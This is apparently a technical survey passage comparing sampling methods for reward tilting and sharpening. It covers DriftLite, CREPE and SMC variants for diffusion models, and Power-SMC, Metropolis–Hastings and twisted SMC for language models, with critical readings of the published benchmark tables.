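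A high reward score does not show that a sampler draws from the tilted distribution, since a sampler that returned the same high-reward picture every time would also score well. Scores also depend on which network supplies the reward. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff in Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, used ImageReward to select pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion. For each version, at least one sampler beat best-of-8 on ImageReward, but best-of-8 scored highest for three of the four on HPSv2, another network trained on human preferences.

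### DriftLite against guidance and guided SMC

On the 30-dimensional mixture the score is exact, so any error comes from the sampler. Ren and colleagues varied β and the tilting strength. The reward tilts used r(x) = −½‖x − μ‖² for a fixed point μ. The table gives sliced Wasserstein distances, averaged over five runs, for guided SMC and for the energy-controlling version of DriftLite with resampling.

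| Target | Guided SMC | DriftLite, energy-controlling |
|---|---|---|
| Annealed, β = 2.5 | 13.9 | 1.00 |
| Annealed, β = 3 | 18.3 | 1.67 |
| Tilted, λ = 1/400 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Tilted, λ = 1/300 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Tilted, λ = 1/200 | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Tilted, λ = 1/100 | 2.63 | 0.23 |

The extra drift made no clear difference for the two weakest tilts, but it reduced the error by a factor of 11 at λ = 1/100. The variance-controlling version did even better at annealing, with errors of 0.64, 0.61 and 0.69 at β = 1.5, 2 and 3, while the error of guidance alone rose from 11.9 to 19.6. At β = 3, guided SMC was barely better than guidance alone, so its weights had become almost useless.

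The variance-controlling version is also more accurate at equal running time. At β = 2.5, its error was 1.75, compared with 18.9 for guided SMC.

All the modes in this mixture have the same width and weight, so their shares hardly change as the noise falls. This makes the mixture an easy case in one respect, because it doesn't test mode switching.

The two physical systems, DW-4 and LJ-13, use learned scores and 1,000 steps, with 32,768 SMC particles for DW-4 and 8,192 for LJ-13. The reward pulls the physical particles in each system towards their common centre. Each cell gives the error of guided SMC, followed by that of variance-controlling DriftLite with resampling.

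| Target | Configurations | Interparticle distances | Energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DW-4, annealed, β = 1.5 | 0.143 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.037 | 0.026 / 0.020 |
| DW-4, tilted, λ = 0.8 | 0.160 / 0.065 | 0.150 / 0.149 | 0.536 / 0.520 |
| LJ-13, annealed, β = 1.5 | 0.190 / 0.024 | 0.022 / 0.018 | 3.52 / 3.01 |
| LJ-13, annealed, β = 2 | 0.423 / 0.092 | 0.017 / 0.007 | 4.25 / 1.96 |
| LJ-13, tilted, λ = 0.5 | 0.049 / 0.015 | 0.016 / 0.016 | 1.28 / 1.22 |

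DriftLite reduces the configuration error by a factor of 2.5 to 8, but the errors in distances and energies barely change except for LJ-13 at β = 2. This is probably because the configuration error compares raw coordinates, which depend on the cluster's orientation and the numbering of its identical particles. Copies made by resampling share both, so a batch full of near-copies has a large configuration error even if every copy has a sensible structure. If so, DriftLite helps in these tests mainly by making the samples more diverse.

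In the two tilted tests, the average energy is too high by almost the same amount for both samplers. This suggests a shared cause, such as the learned score or the finite number of steps, which more even weights would not remove.

The hardest test cooled LJ-13 from temperature 1 to 0.4. At 0.4, the histogram of interparticle distances has a third peak that is almost absent at 1. Only DriftLite with resampling reproduced all three peaks. This is better evidence than most of the error scores, because the sampler had to find a structure that is rare in the training data. It is harder to judge how the gap grows with β on DW-4 because the published baseline rows for β = 2 and β = 2.5 are identical, probably due to a copying error.

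The largest test used Boltz-2, with the reward that penalises physically impossible structures. Violations are total counts, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Fully valid structures | Bond length violations | Bond angle violations | Atoms with the wrong handedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-2 alone | 0.374 | 55 | 133 | 118 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 0.379 | 53 | 127 | 126 |
| Guided SMC | 0.838 | 42 | 98 | 2.3 |
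| DriftLite | 0.856 | 24 | 61 | 1.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from following the reward gradient, which guided SMC and DriftLite both do. Feynman–Kac steering hardly changes the results, probably because it only selects among structures that Boltz-2 already produces. If the model makes the same mistake in every sample of a complex, there is no good structure to select. DriftLite's extra drift adds less than two percentage points to the valid fraction but removes more than a third of the remaining bond violations. The benchmark checks the same rules that the reward enforces, so it measures success at the task but doesn't test whether the structures follow the tilted distribution.

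### Replica exchange against SMC

On peptides of increasing size, He and colleagues compared CREPE with three SMC samplers: RNE, a Feynman–Kac corrector with the target-score drift, and a Feynman–Kac corrector with tempered noise. The table gives the energy error, which is the total variation distance between energy histograms, and the slow-motion error. The slow-motion error is the maximum mean discrepancy after projecting the samples onto the molecule's two slowest motions, so it is more sensitive to missing modes.

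| Peptide | Error | Corrector, target score | Corrector, tempered noise | RNE | CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dipeptide, 800 → 300 K | Energy | 0.345 | 0.894 | 0.391 | 0.224 |
| | Slow motions | 0.116 | 0.108 | 0.168 | 0.096 |
| Tetrapeptide, 800 → 500 K | Energy | 0.122 | 0.436 | 0.154 | 0.122 |
| | Slow motions | 0.183 | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.035 |
| Hexapeptide, 800 → 600 K | Energy | 0.091 | 0.206 | 0.087 | 0.398 |
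| | Slow motions | 0.088 | 0.068 | 0.042 | 0.009 |

CREPE covers the slow motions best on all three peptides, with a wider lead on the two bigger ones, but on the hexapeptide it has by far the worst energies. According to He and colleagues, the pretrained model is probably less accurate for this molecule, and CREPE amplifies the error by repeatedly passing samples through the model. This test has the mildest cooling of the three (β = 1.33), so strong annealing cannot be the cause.

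The comparison with RNE is less favourable to CREPE than it looks. To keep the test fair, He and colleagues gave both methods the same proposal, which applies the full annealed score when denoising and adds nothing to the noising step. In RNE's own test on the same dipeptide cooling, splitting the score term between the two steps reduced the energy error to 0.034. The trained models may differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but CREPE's error of 0.224 is probably far from the best possible. CREPE could use the same split, but nobody seems to have tested this.

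The task on ImageNet-64, a set of small photographs labeled by class, was to correct the bias of classifier-free guidance. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

| Samples | ImageReward, corrector | ImageReward, CREPE | FID, corrector | FID, CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.29 | −0.30 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| 32 | −0.14 | −0.21 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
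| 128 | −0.03 | −0.09 | 1.89 | 1.86 |
| 512 | −0.08 | 0.09 | 1.96 | 1.79 |

The corrector is slightly better with few samples, as expected, because He and colleagues counted CREPE's burn-in samples too. CREPE overtakes it on FID at 128 samples and on ImageReward at 512. Neither is consistently better on CLIP score. The differences are small and have no error bars. FID is also an imperfect test of this task, since strong guidance deliberately targets a different distribution from that of real images. The sample pictures support the claim about diversity more directly, because CREPE's vary more within a batch than the corrector's, which look alike.

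The last comparison steered a text diffusion model towards positive or negative sentiment, using a prompt that named the sentiment. It tested the same four guidance strengths, from 1.0 to 1.8, for both the target and the proposal. CREPE's text had much lower perplexity than SMC's at every setting, by up to a factor of five at the strongest target. The two methods expressed the requested sentiment about equally often, except at a target strength of 1.4 and a proposal strength of 1.0, where CREPE's accuracy dropped. He and colleagues suggest that one bad sample can throw off later ones, because the chain keeps refining its own output. Low perplexity doesn't prove that the text is good, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. A measure of diversity would have made the result more convincing.

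### Image rewards at equal compute

Su and colleagues gave every method 240 network evaluations per prompt, enough for eight particles with 30 steps each. None used reward gradients. Best-of-8 ran the particles independently. Top-k search kept the highest-scoring particles at five checkpoints, and soft value-based decoding (SVDD) chose the best candidate within each group of particles. The SMC samplers used the "max" and "difference" potentials of Feynman–Kac steering.

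Su and colleagues also proposed two changes to SMC. One raises λ gradually from zero to its full value, so that unreliable early rewards count for less. This leaves the target the same, because the incremental weights of the difference potential still multiply to exp(λr). The other starts with 12 particles and reduces them in stages to 4, which moves computation to the early steps without increasing the total. The table shows their results averaged over the four versions of Stable Diffusion.

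| Method | ImageReward | HPSv2 | GenEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 1.19 | 0.300 | 60.0 |
| Top-k search | 1.22 | 0.297 | 60.5 |
| SVDD | 1.16 | 0.297 | 60.2 |
| SMC, max potential | 1.20 | 0.298 | 60.1 |
| SMC, difference potential | 1.18 | 0.296 | 59.0 |
| SMC, difference potential, both changes | 1.27 | 0.299 | 62.0 |

Ordinary SMC is no better than best-of-8. When λ is raised gradually and the number of particles is reduced, SMC has the highest ImageReward and beats best-of-8 on GenEval for all four models. The GenEval lead is modest, and each model's score has a standard error of about two points if, as the percentages suggest, the benchmark used one image for each of its 553 prompts. Most of the gain comes from raising λ gradually. That change alone raises the difference potential's average GenEval score from 59.0 to 61.5, whereas reducing the number of particles did not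 improve GenEval with the max potential.

Two smaller experiments by Su and colleagues help explain these results. In the first, they generated 16 pictures for each of 100 prompts and compared the ranking of the rewards during generation with the final ranking. The two rankings were only weakly related in the early steps, because the denoised estimates are blurred. In the second, they resampled only once per run and varied the step at which they did so. Resampling early had little effect or made the pictures worse, while resampling in the middle helped most. Resampling late helped less because the content of the picture is already fixed by then, even though the rewards are reliable.

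*Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) keeps all the particles instead of resampling, and guides them towards whichever denoised estimate has the highest reward. On GenEval prompts, it outperformed both best-of-n and SMC with comparable compute. The paper attributes SMC's weaker results to resampling, which turns particles into copies of one another and so reduces exploration. Guiding every particle towards one image could also reduce variety, and the method is not designed to sample from the reward-tilted distribution.

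SMC leads more clearly in one test on text. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that SMC averages 57.5 on four reasoning and coding benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for best-of-n with matched compute. On images, best-of-n is a strong baseline that many papers leave out.

### Costs and conditions

The samplers differ in what they require as well as in accuracy. For annealing alone, the column on reward information does not apply.

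| Sampler | Information from the reward | Samples in memory | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Values for finished samples | One, if run in sequence | n unguided runs |
| Feynman–Kac steering | Values during generation | N | N unguided runs |
| Guided SMC | Gradient, and second derivatives for position-based weights | N | About 3 times the unguided time on Boltz-2 |
| DriftLite | Gradient and second derivatives | N | 1 to 6 times that of guided SMC |
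| CREPE | Values; the gradient is optional | One per noise level | As many network evaluations as SMC for the same number of samples, but in sequence |

The tests also differ in scale. A single run on the 30-dimensional mixture used 8,192 particles for 500 steps, or about 4 million score evaluations, while the image tests allowed 240 evaluations per prompt. DriftLite's accuracy with thousands of particles is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with eight, because its least-squares fit estimates averages from the particles themselves, and eight particles give poor estimates.

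Almost all of these comparisons come from the inventors of one of the competing methods, who chose the tasks and settings. The RNE baseline shows how much a setting can matter. Ren and colleagues did not test CREPE, and He and colleagues did not test DriftLite, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods. A literature search found no benchmark that tests all the samplers over a range of tilting strengths.

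With that caveat, the results favour DriftLite when the user needs the whole distribution, the reward is smooth enough to differentiate twice, and memory allows a large batch. Its advantage grows with λ, and guided SMC performs just as well when the tilt is weak. CREPE looks better for covering many modes with a long run, provided the pretrained model is accurate. Its burn-in is a disadvantage when the user needs only a handful of samples, and the hexapeptide results show that it is risky to use CREPE without checking the energies.

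When almost every unguided sample breaks a rule that can be written into the reward, as with the handedness of atoms in Boltz-2, the reward gradient matters more than the choice of weights. Best-of-n is the sensible starting point for producing one good image with little compute. SMC with a gradually rising λ is the better-supported next step, though users should judge the images by a measure other than the reward used to select them.

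## Sharpening and steering language models

An autoregressive language model gives the exact probability p(x) of a whole text x as the product of its next-token probabilities. Diffusion models do not provide this probability, which accounts for much of the difficulty of annealing them. For text, annealing means sampling from the power distribution p(x)^α / Z, where x is a complete answer, α is above 1, and Z is the sum of p(x)^α over all possible answers. Z is the only part of this formula that cannot feasibly be computed.

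Interest in this target comes from research on reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes language models much better at mathematics and programming, and several studies suggest that it mainly concentrates probability on solutions the model could already produce. If so, sampling from a sharpened distribution might achieve the same improvement without training. In 2025, Karan and Du found that sharpened sampling could match reinforcement learning on some benchmarks.

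### Tokens and whole answers

Lowering the temperature is the usual way to sharpen a language model, but it does not sample the power distribution. At every token, it raises the next-token probabilities to the power α and rescales them to sum to one.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. At α = 2, token-wise sampling picks A with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Each of the ten complete answers starting with A has probability 0.06, while the only one starting with B has probability 0.4. The squared probabilities add up to 10 × 0.0036 = 0.036 for A and 0.16 for B, so B has probability 0.16/(0.036 + 0.16), or 82%, under the power distribution.

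The two results differ because token-wise sampling rescales again after A, which hides how thinly the probability is spread over the ten endings. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the exact rule for the next token v:

π(v | prefix) ∝ p(v | prefix)^α ζ(v), with ζ(v) = Σ p(ending | prefix, v)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible endings. In the example, ζ(A) = 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 and ζ(B) = 1. The factor ζ has the same role as the Doob h-function, since it depends on everything that could follow.

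Whether B is the better choice depends on what the answers mean. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model asked for 2 + 2 starts with a plan 40% of the time and with a guess 60% of the time. The plan leads to the right answer 95% of the time and the guess 55%. At α = 4, token-wise sampling starts with the guess 83% of the time, while the power distribution starts with the plan 55% of the time. But if the ten endings after A were ten wordings of the same correct answer, sharpening would reduce that answer's probability from 60% to 18%.

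### The Power-SMC weight

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, correct token-wise sampling with importance weights. They generate N texts in parallel, and the intermediate target after each token is p(prefix)^α. Adding a token v multiplies this target by p(v | prefix)^α, so a token drawn from a proposal q has the incremental weight p(v | prefix)^α / q(v). If q is the token-wise sharpened distribution, q(v) = p(v | prefix)^α / Σ_u p(u | prefix)^α, the numerator cancels and leaves

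w = Σ_u p(u | prefix)^α.

Token-wise sampling divides by this constant, which is the same for every v. Azizi and colleagues prove that no other proposal based only on the prefix has this property.

In the example, the first weight is 0.52 for every particle. At the second token, particles that started with A get a weight of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, while those that started with B get a weight of 1. The weighted share of B is then 0.31/(0.31 + 0.69 × 0.1), or 82%, which matches the target distribution.

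The weights still vary between prefixes. A particle loses weight whenever the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and these losses accumulate over hundreds of tokens. Power-SMC checks the ESS every 64 tokens and resamples when it falls below N/2. It also raises the exponent gradually from 1 to α over the first 100 tokens. Each increase only multiplies the weight by a known power of p(prefix), whereas for a diffusion model it would require the unknown density. Azizi and colleagues tested both features with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy was about 76% with both, 74.0% without the gradual increase and 72.6% without resampling.

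### Three samplers compared

Karan and Du's sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings method, which revises a single answer again and again. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe how it works. The sampler extends the answer by a block of tokens and then makes ten attempts to improve it. Each attempt picks a random position, rewrites everything after it at low temperature, and accepts the new answer x′ with probability

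min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α · q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)},

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing that rewrite. In the example, the sampler always accepts a rewrite from A to B, but accepts one from B to A only a tenth of the time. The attempts have to run one after another, so even fast hardware needs a long time per answer.

Ji and colleagues estimate ζ instead. It equals the average of p(ending)^{α−1} over endings drawn from the model, so they sample eight endings, or rollouts, for each of eight candidates. The estimated probabilities are biased because they are ratios of random averages. A jackknife correction, which recomputes the estimate with each rollout left out in turn, reduces the bias from order 1/M to order 1/M² for M rollouts.

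Azizi and colleagues report that Power-SMC is 7 to 40 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings on Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the benchmark. On MATH500, it took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times for Metropolis–Hastings. With the smaller model Phi-3.5-mini, Power-SMC was only about 5 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings on MATH500. Ji and colleagues found that their rollout method was between 2.5 and about 11 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings.

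These figures measure the waiting time for one answer. Power-SMC uses a lot of computation in total because it generates 64 texts in parallel, on hardware that would otherwise be partly idle. For Karan and Du's method, Ji and colleagues cite an overhead of only about 9 times ordinary sampling on MATH500. Power-SMC would probably lose much of its speed advantage on a server already busy with many users.

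Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because reported scores vary even for ordinary sampling, from 36% to 51% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. Zhou and colleagues ran all the samplers in the same set-up, using their own implementations of Power-SMC and the rollout method. The table shows their results averaged over five models. HumanEval tests Python programming, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and AIME 2026 tests olympiad-style mathematics.

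| Correct answers (%) | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 48.6 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 2.8 |
| Low temperature, token-wise | 63.9 | 64.3 | 33.0 | 5.4 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 67.6 | 67.0 | 32.9 | 7.6 |
| Rollout estimates | 68.7 | 64.9 | 32.4 | 7.9 |
| Power-SMC | 69.2 | 65.7 | 32.4 | 7.9 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, entropy cuts | 69.9 | 68.4 | 34.1 | 8.9 |

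Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, accounts for about three quarters of Power-SMC's gain on MATH500 and nearly all of its gain on HumanEval. On GPQA, none of the three established samplers does better than a lower temperature.

The last row is Zhou and colleagues' own method. A random cut rarely falls early enough to change the overall approach, such as the choice between two proof strategies, so most rewrites only alter details. Their sampler instead cuts where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. When they rewrote solutions from the positions with the largest jumps, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% for the smallest jumps. In an idealised model of reasoning as a branching tree, they prove that the number of steps needed grows with the number of decisions instead of the number of tokens.

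Azizi and colleagues also report that Power-SMC beats a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, by 22 points on HumanEval. This comparison looks unreliable because, in their tests, ordinary sampling from the model without GRPO training scores 64.0%, which is higher than the GRPO score of 56.1%. Ji and colleagues list the same GRPO score next to 32.9% for ordinary sampling, so the 64.0% and 56.1% probably come from different test set-ups. On MATH500, GRPO scores higher than Power-SMC, at 74.0% against 71.5%.

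### Sampling or searching

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that none of these samplers reaches the power distribution with realistic computation. In their October study, Power-SMC's ESS fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final particles shared only six distinct prefixes. On one MATH500 problem, the log probabilities of Power-SMC's answers stayed in nearly the same narrow band at α = 1.5, 2 and 4, although a correct sampler would produce more probable answers as α grows.

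They find similar problems in the other two samplers. At large α, Metropolis–Hastings accepts almost only more probable answers, so it behaves like a hill climber. In the rollout method, the log probabilities of long continuations can differ by hundreds, so the most probable rollout determines the average.

If the samplers only search for probable answers, a simpler search should work just as well. Talwar and colleagues sampled 16 texts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. They also fine-tuned each model towards the power distribution. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can target this distribution because it is a reward tilt with r(x) = log p(x) and λ = α − 1. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 at α = 4.

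| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Best-of-n by average log probability | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Keep the four most probable | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuned towards the power distribution | failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

The simple search recovers most of Power-SMC's gain on these problems, but it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points below Power-SMC on GPQA.

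Fine-tuning gave the best result for the Instruct model, raising its GPQA score to 41.0%, compared with 35.8% for Power-SMC. Qwen2.5-7B, however, collapsed to very short answers when fine-tuned. The target distribution itself favors such answers. Suppose a ten-token guess has probability 0.001, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over different wordings of a 300-token solution whose tokens have average probability 0.9. At α = 4, a sample from the power distribution is almost always the guess. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers avoid short answers only because they fail to converge.

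That conclusion seems right for models with no strong habit of writing long answers, but the fine-tuned models are not exact samplers either. Their training minimises KL(q‖target), where q is the fine-tuned model, and this divergence penalises missing modes only weakly. The evidence that α makes little difference is also thin, since the plotted comparison covers one problem and one model. Ji and colleagues found that their sampler's accuracy depends on α, and was best at 4 or 5 and worse at 1 and 8. But α also changes how strongly their method sharpens each token, so this dependence does not show that the sampler follows the power distribution.

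Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence that the samplers do more than best-of-n. They let best-of-n generate at least as many tokens as their entropy-cut sampler, then chose the best-of-n answer with the highest average log probability. The entropy-cut sampler beat low-temperature best-of-n in five of six comparisons. However, a search that revises its answers could also beat best-of-n without sampling correctly.

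### Sharpening before a vote

Many systems sample several solutions and return the most common final answer. Yang, Sun and Ma found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (August 2026) that sharpening can harm this vote. They drew eight ordinary solutions per problem and compared equal votes with votes weighted by p(x)³, which approximate the power distribution at α = 4 given enough samples. Weighting lowered the score in seven of nine model-benchmark combinations. In the worst case, the score fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single ordinary sample.

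In one representative setting, the weights raised the average share of probability on correct solutions from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072. As with the ten wordings, a correct answer supported by many moderately probable solutions can lose to a wrong answer with one very probable solution.

Eight samples are far too few for weights this uneven, though. If the log probabilities of two solutions differ by 5, their weights differ by a factor of 3.3 million, so a single solution usually decides the vote. The experiment is therefore closer to picking the most likely of eight samples than to a vote among eight samples from the power distribution. Yang and colleagues checked the weighting on 1,118 questions, and a weighted vote gave the same answer as eight separate Power-SMC runs on 99.6% of them. But in that check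 they weighted the final particles of a Power-SMC run, whereas in the main experiment they weighted ordinary samples.

Their remedy replaces each solution's likelihood with its rank among the eight solutions and flattens the weights of the top-ranked ones. It beat equal voting in five of the nine settings, tied in one, and lost by at most one point in the other three.

Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, try to keep more distinct solutions alive. This September study shares most of its authors with Power-SMC. Ordinary systematic resampling makes all weights equal, so a particle with a tenth of the average weight disappears 90% of the time. The Chopthin method only limits the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, here to about 5.8. At each resampling, it computes a threshold a from the current weights and treats the particles as follows:

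- A particle with weight w below a survives with probability w/a and continues with weight a.
- A particle with a weight between a and about 2.9a continues unchanged.
- A heavier particle splits into copies that share its weight.

Each particle keeps its weight on average, so the target stays the same. At the end, the method merges identical texts and groups equivalent answers. It then returns the answer that appears in the largest number of distinct texts, using the weights only to break ties.

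With 32 particles and α = 2, Chopthin's final batch contained a correct answer more often than Power-SMC's in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Chopthin with the vote matched or beat Power-SMC's accuracy in 14 of 15. Averaged over all 15, accuracy was 55.7% for Power-SMC, 56.3% with Chopthin alone, 57.3% with the vote alone and 58.1% with both, so most of the improvement comes from voting. The largest gain, 10.6 points for Qwen3-4B on GPQA, mostly recovers accuracy that Power-SMC had lost relative to ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling scored 39.9%, Power-SMC 29.8% and Chopthin with the vote 40.4%.

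Both voting studies suggest that likelihood poorly predicts which of several finished solutions is correct. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that their vote is no longer a sample from the power distribution. Voting among independent samples is a strong baseline when answers are short enough to compare. In Ji and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vote among 16 samples solved 78.9% of MATH500, compared with 75.8% for their power sampler. Voting scored slightly lower than the power sampler on HumanEval and GPQA.

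Separate Power-SMC runs can produce varied answers even when the samples within each run lose variety. Azizi and colleagues found that 16 independent runs included a correct solution for about 98% of MATH500 problems, compared with about 90% for 16 samples from the GRPO model. Talwar and colleagues found much poorer coverage, but they drew all their answers from the particles of a single run.

### Learned twists for reward tilts

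Power-SMC is a special case of an earlier method for steering text. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, sample from p(x) exp(λ r(x)), where the reward r may depend on the complete text. They train a network to supply the twist ψ_t(prefix), an estimate of the Doob h-function. A token v drawn from a proposal q then has the incremental weight

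w = [p(v | prefix)/q(v)] · ψ_t(prefix, v)/ψ_{t−1}(prefix).

The best proposal draws the next token v in proportion to p(v | prefix) ψ_t(prefix, v), which makes the weight the same for every v. Setting the reward to log p(x) and the twist to ψ_t = p(prefix)^{α−1} gives Power-SMC, with weight Σ_u p(u | prefix)^α.

Zhao and colleagues train the twist by comparing two sets of prefixes. The update follows

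E_target[∇ log ψ_t] − E_current[∇ log ψ_t],

where the gradients are with respect to the network's parameters. It raises the twist on prefixes of texts from the target and lowers it on prefixes that the current twist favours. The two averages are equal once the intermediate target has the right distribution of prefixes. If suitable texts are not too rare, rejection sampling supplies exact examples from the target. Otherwise the weighted particles of the current sampler stand in for them. The update minimises KL(target‖current), which heavily penalises missing parts of the target, so it should reduce the risk of discarding prefixes that could still lead to a good text.

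To find rare harmful outputs, one test used a small story-writing model to generate stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling can need hundreds of thousands of draws to find one such story. Resampling large batches of ordinary samples with a learned twist made the search feasible. Drawing tokens from the twisted proposal instead required far fewer particles, and resampling then made no visible difference.

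Zhao and colleagues also used the KL divergence to measure how close their samplers came to the target. The divergence depends on the unknown constant log Z, which SMC can bound from both sides. An ordinary run gives a lower bound on average, and a run that includes one exact sample from the target gives an upper bound. On a milder version of the toxicity task, KL(sampler‖target) was 1.11 for the learned twist and 0.98 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. KL(target‖sampler) was 1.07 for the twist and 1.32 for PPO, which suggests that PPO misses more of the target. When the task was to fill in text before a given ending, a different fine-tuning method came closer to the target than the twist in both directions. All these tests used small models.

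### Masked diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models start with every token hidden and reveal the text over several steps, in any order. Feynman–Kac steering already applies SMC to them, with a twist estimated from sampled completions. Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, improve its proposals without gradients or training. At every step, each of N particles works as follows:

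1. It draws M candidate next states from the model.
2. It gives each candidate the weight ψ(candidate)/ψ(current state).
3. It picks one candidate in proportion to these weights.
4. It multiplies its own weight by the average of the M candidate weights.

Step 3 approximates the best proposal, and the average in step 4 is less noisy than the weight of a single draw. A "fully adapted" version draws candidates for each particle before resampling, so copies of the same particle can continue with different candidates.

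The division in step 2 is essential because without it the successive twists do not cancel. The expected reward then counts once at every step instead of once overall, and the sampler converges to the wrong distribution however many particles it uses. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues point out that an earlier nested algorithm in the tutorial by Uehara and colleagues omits the denominator and so has this problem.

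They steered the model MDLM towards toxic text and, in a separate task, towards fluent text, with λ = 10, N = 4 and M = 8.

| Method | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.3% | 85.3 |
| Best-of-n | 2.2% | 55.5 |
| Ordinary SMC | 25% | 49.0 |
| Nested SMC | 39% | 42.3 |
| Fully adapted nested SMC | 40% | 42.9 |

The methods used the same number of diffusion network evaluations, but not the same number of reward evaluations. The twist averages over four completions, so a nested particle needs 32 reward evaluations per step, compared with four for ordinary SMC. For fluency, the reward comes from GPT-2-XL, a much larger network than MDLM. Doubling N to 8 raised the toxic share for ordinary SMC from 25% to 57%, a bigger gain than nesting gave at N = 4. Nesting at N = 8 raised it further, to 70%. The fully adapted version helped most when the classifier scored 300 tokens, with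 47% toxic compared with 30% for plain nesting and 29% for ordinary SMC.

*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (February 2026) weights each particle by the model's own confidence in the tokens it has revealed, with no external reward. This makes it more like power sampling than steering. As with the power samplers, benchmark accuracy alone cannot show whether its samples follow a sharpened distribution.
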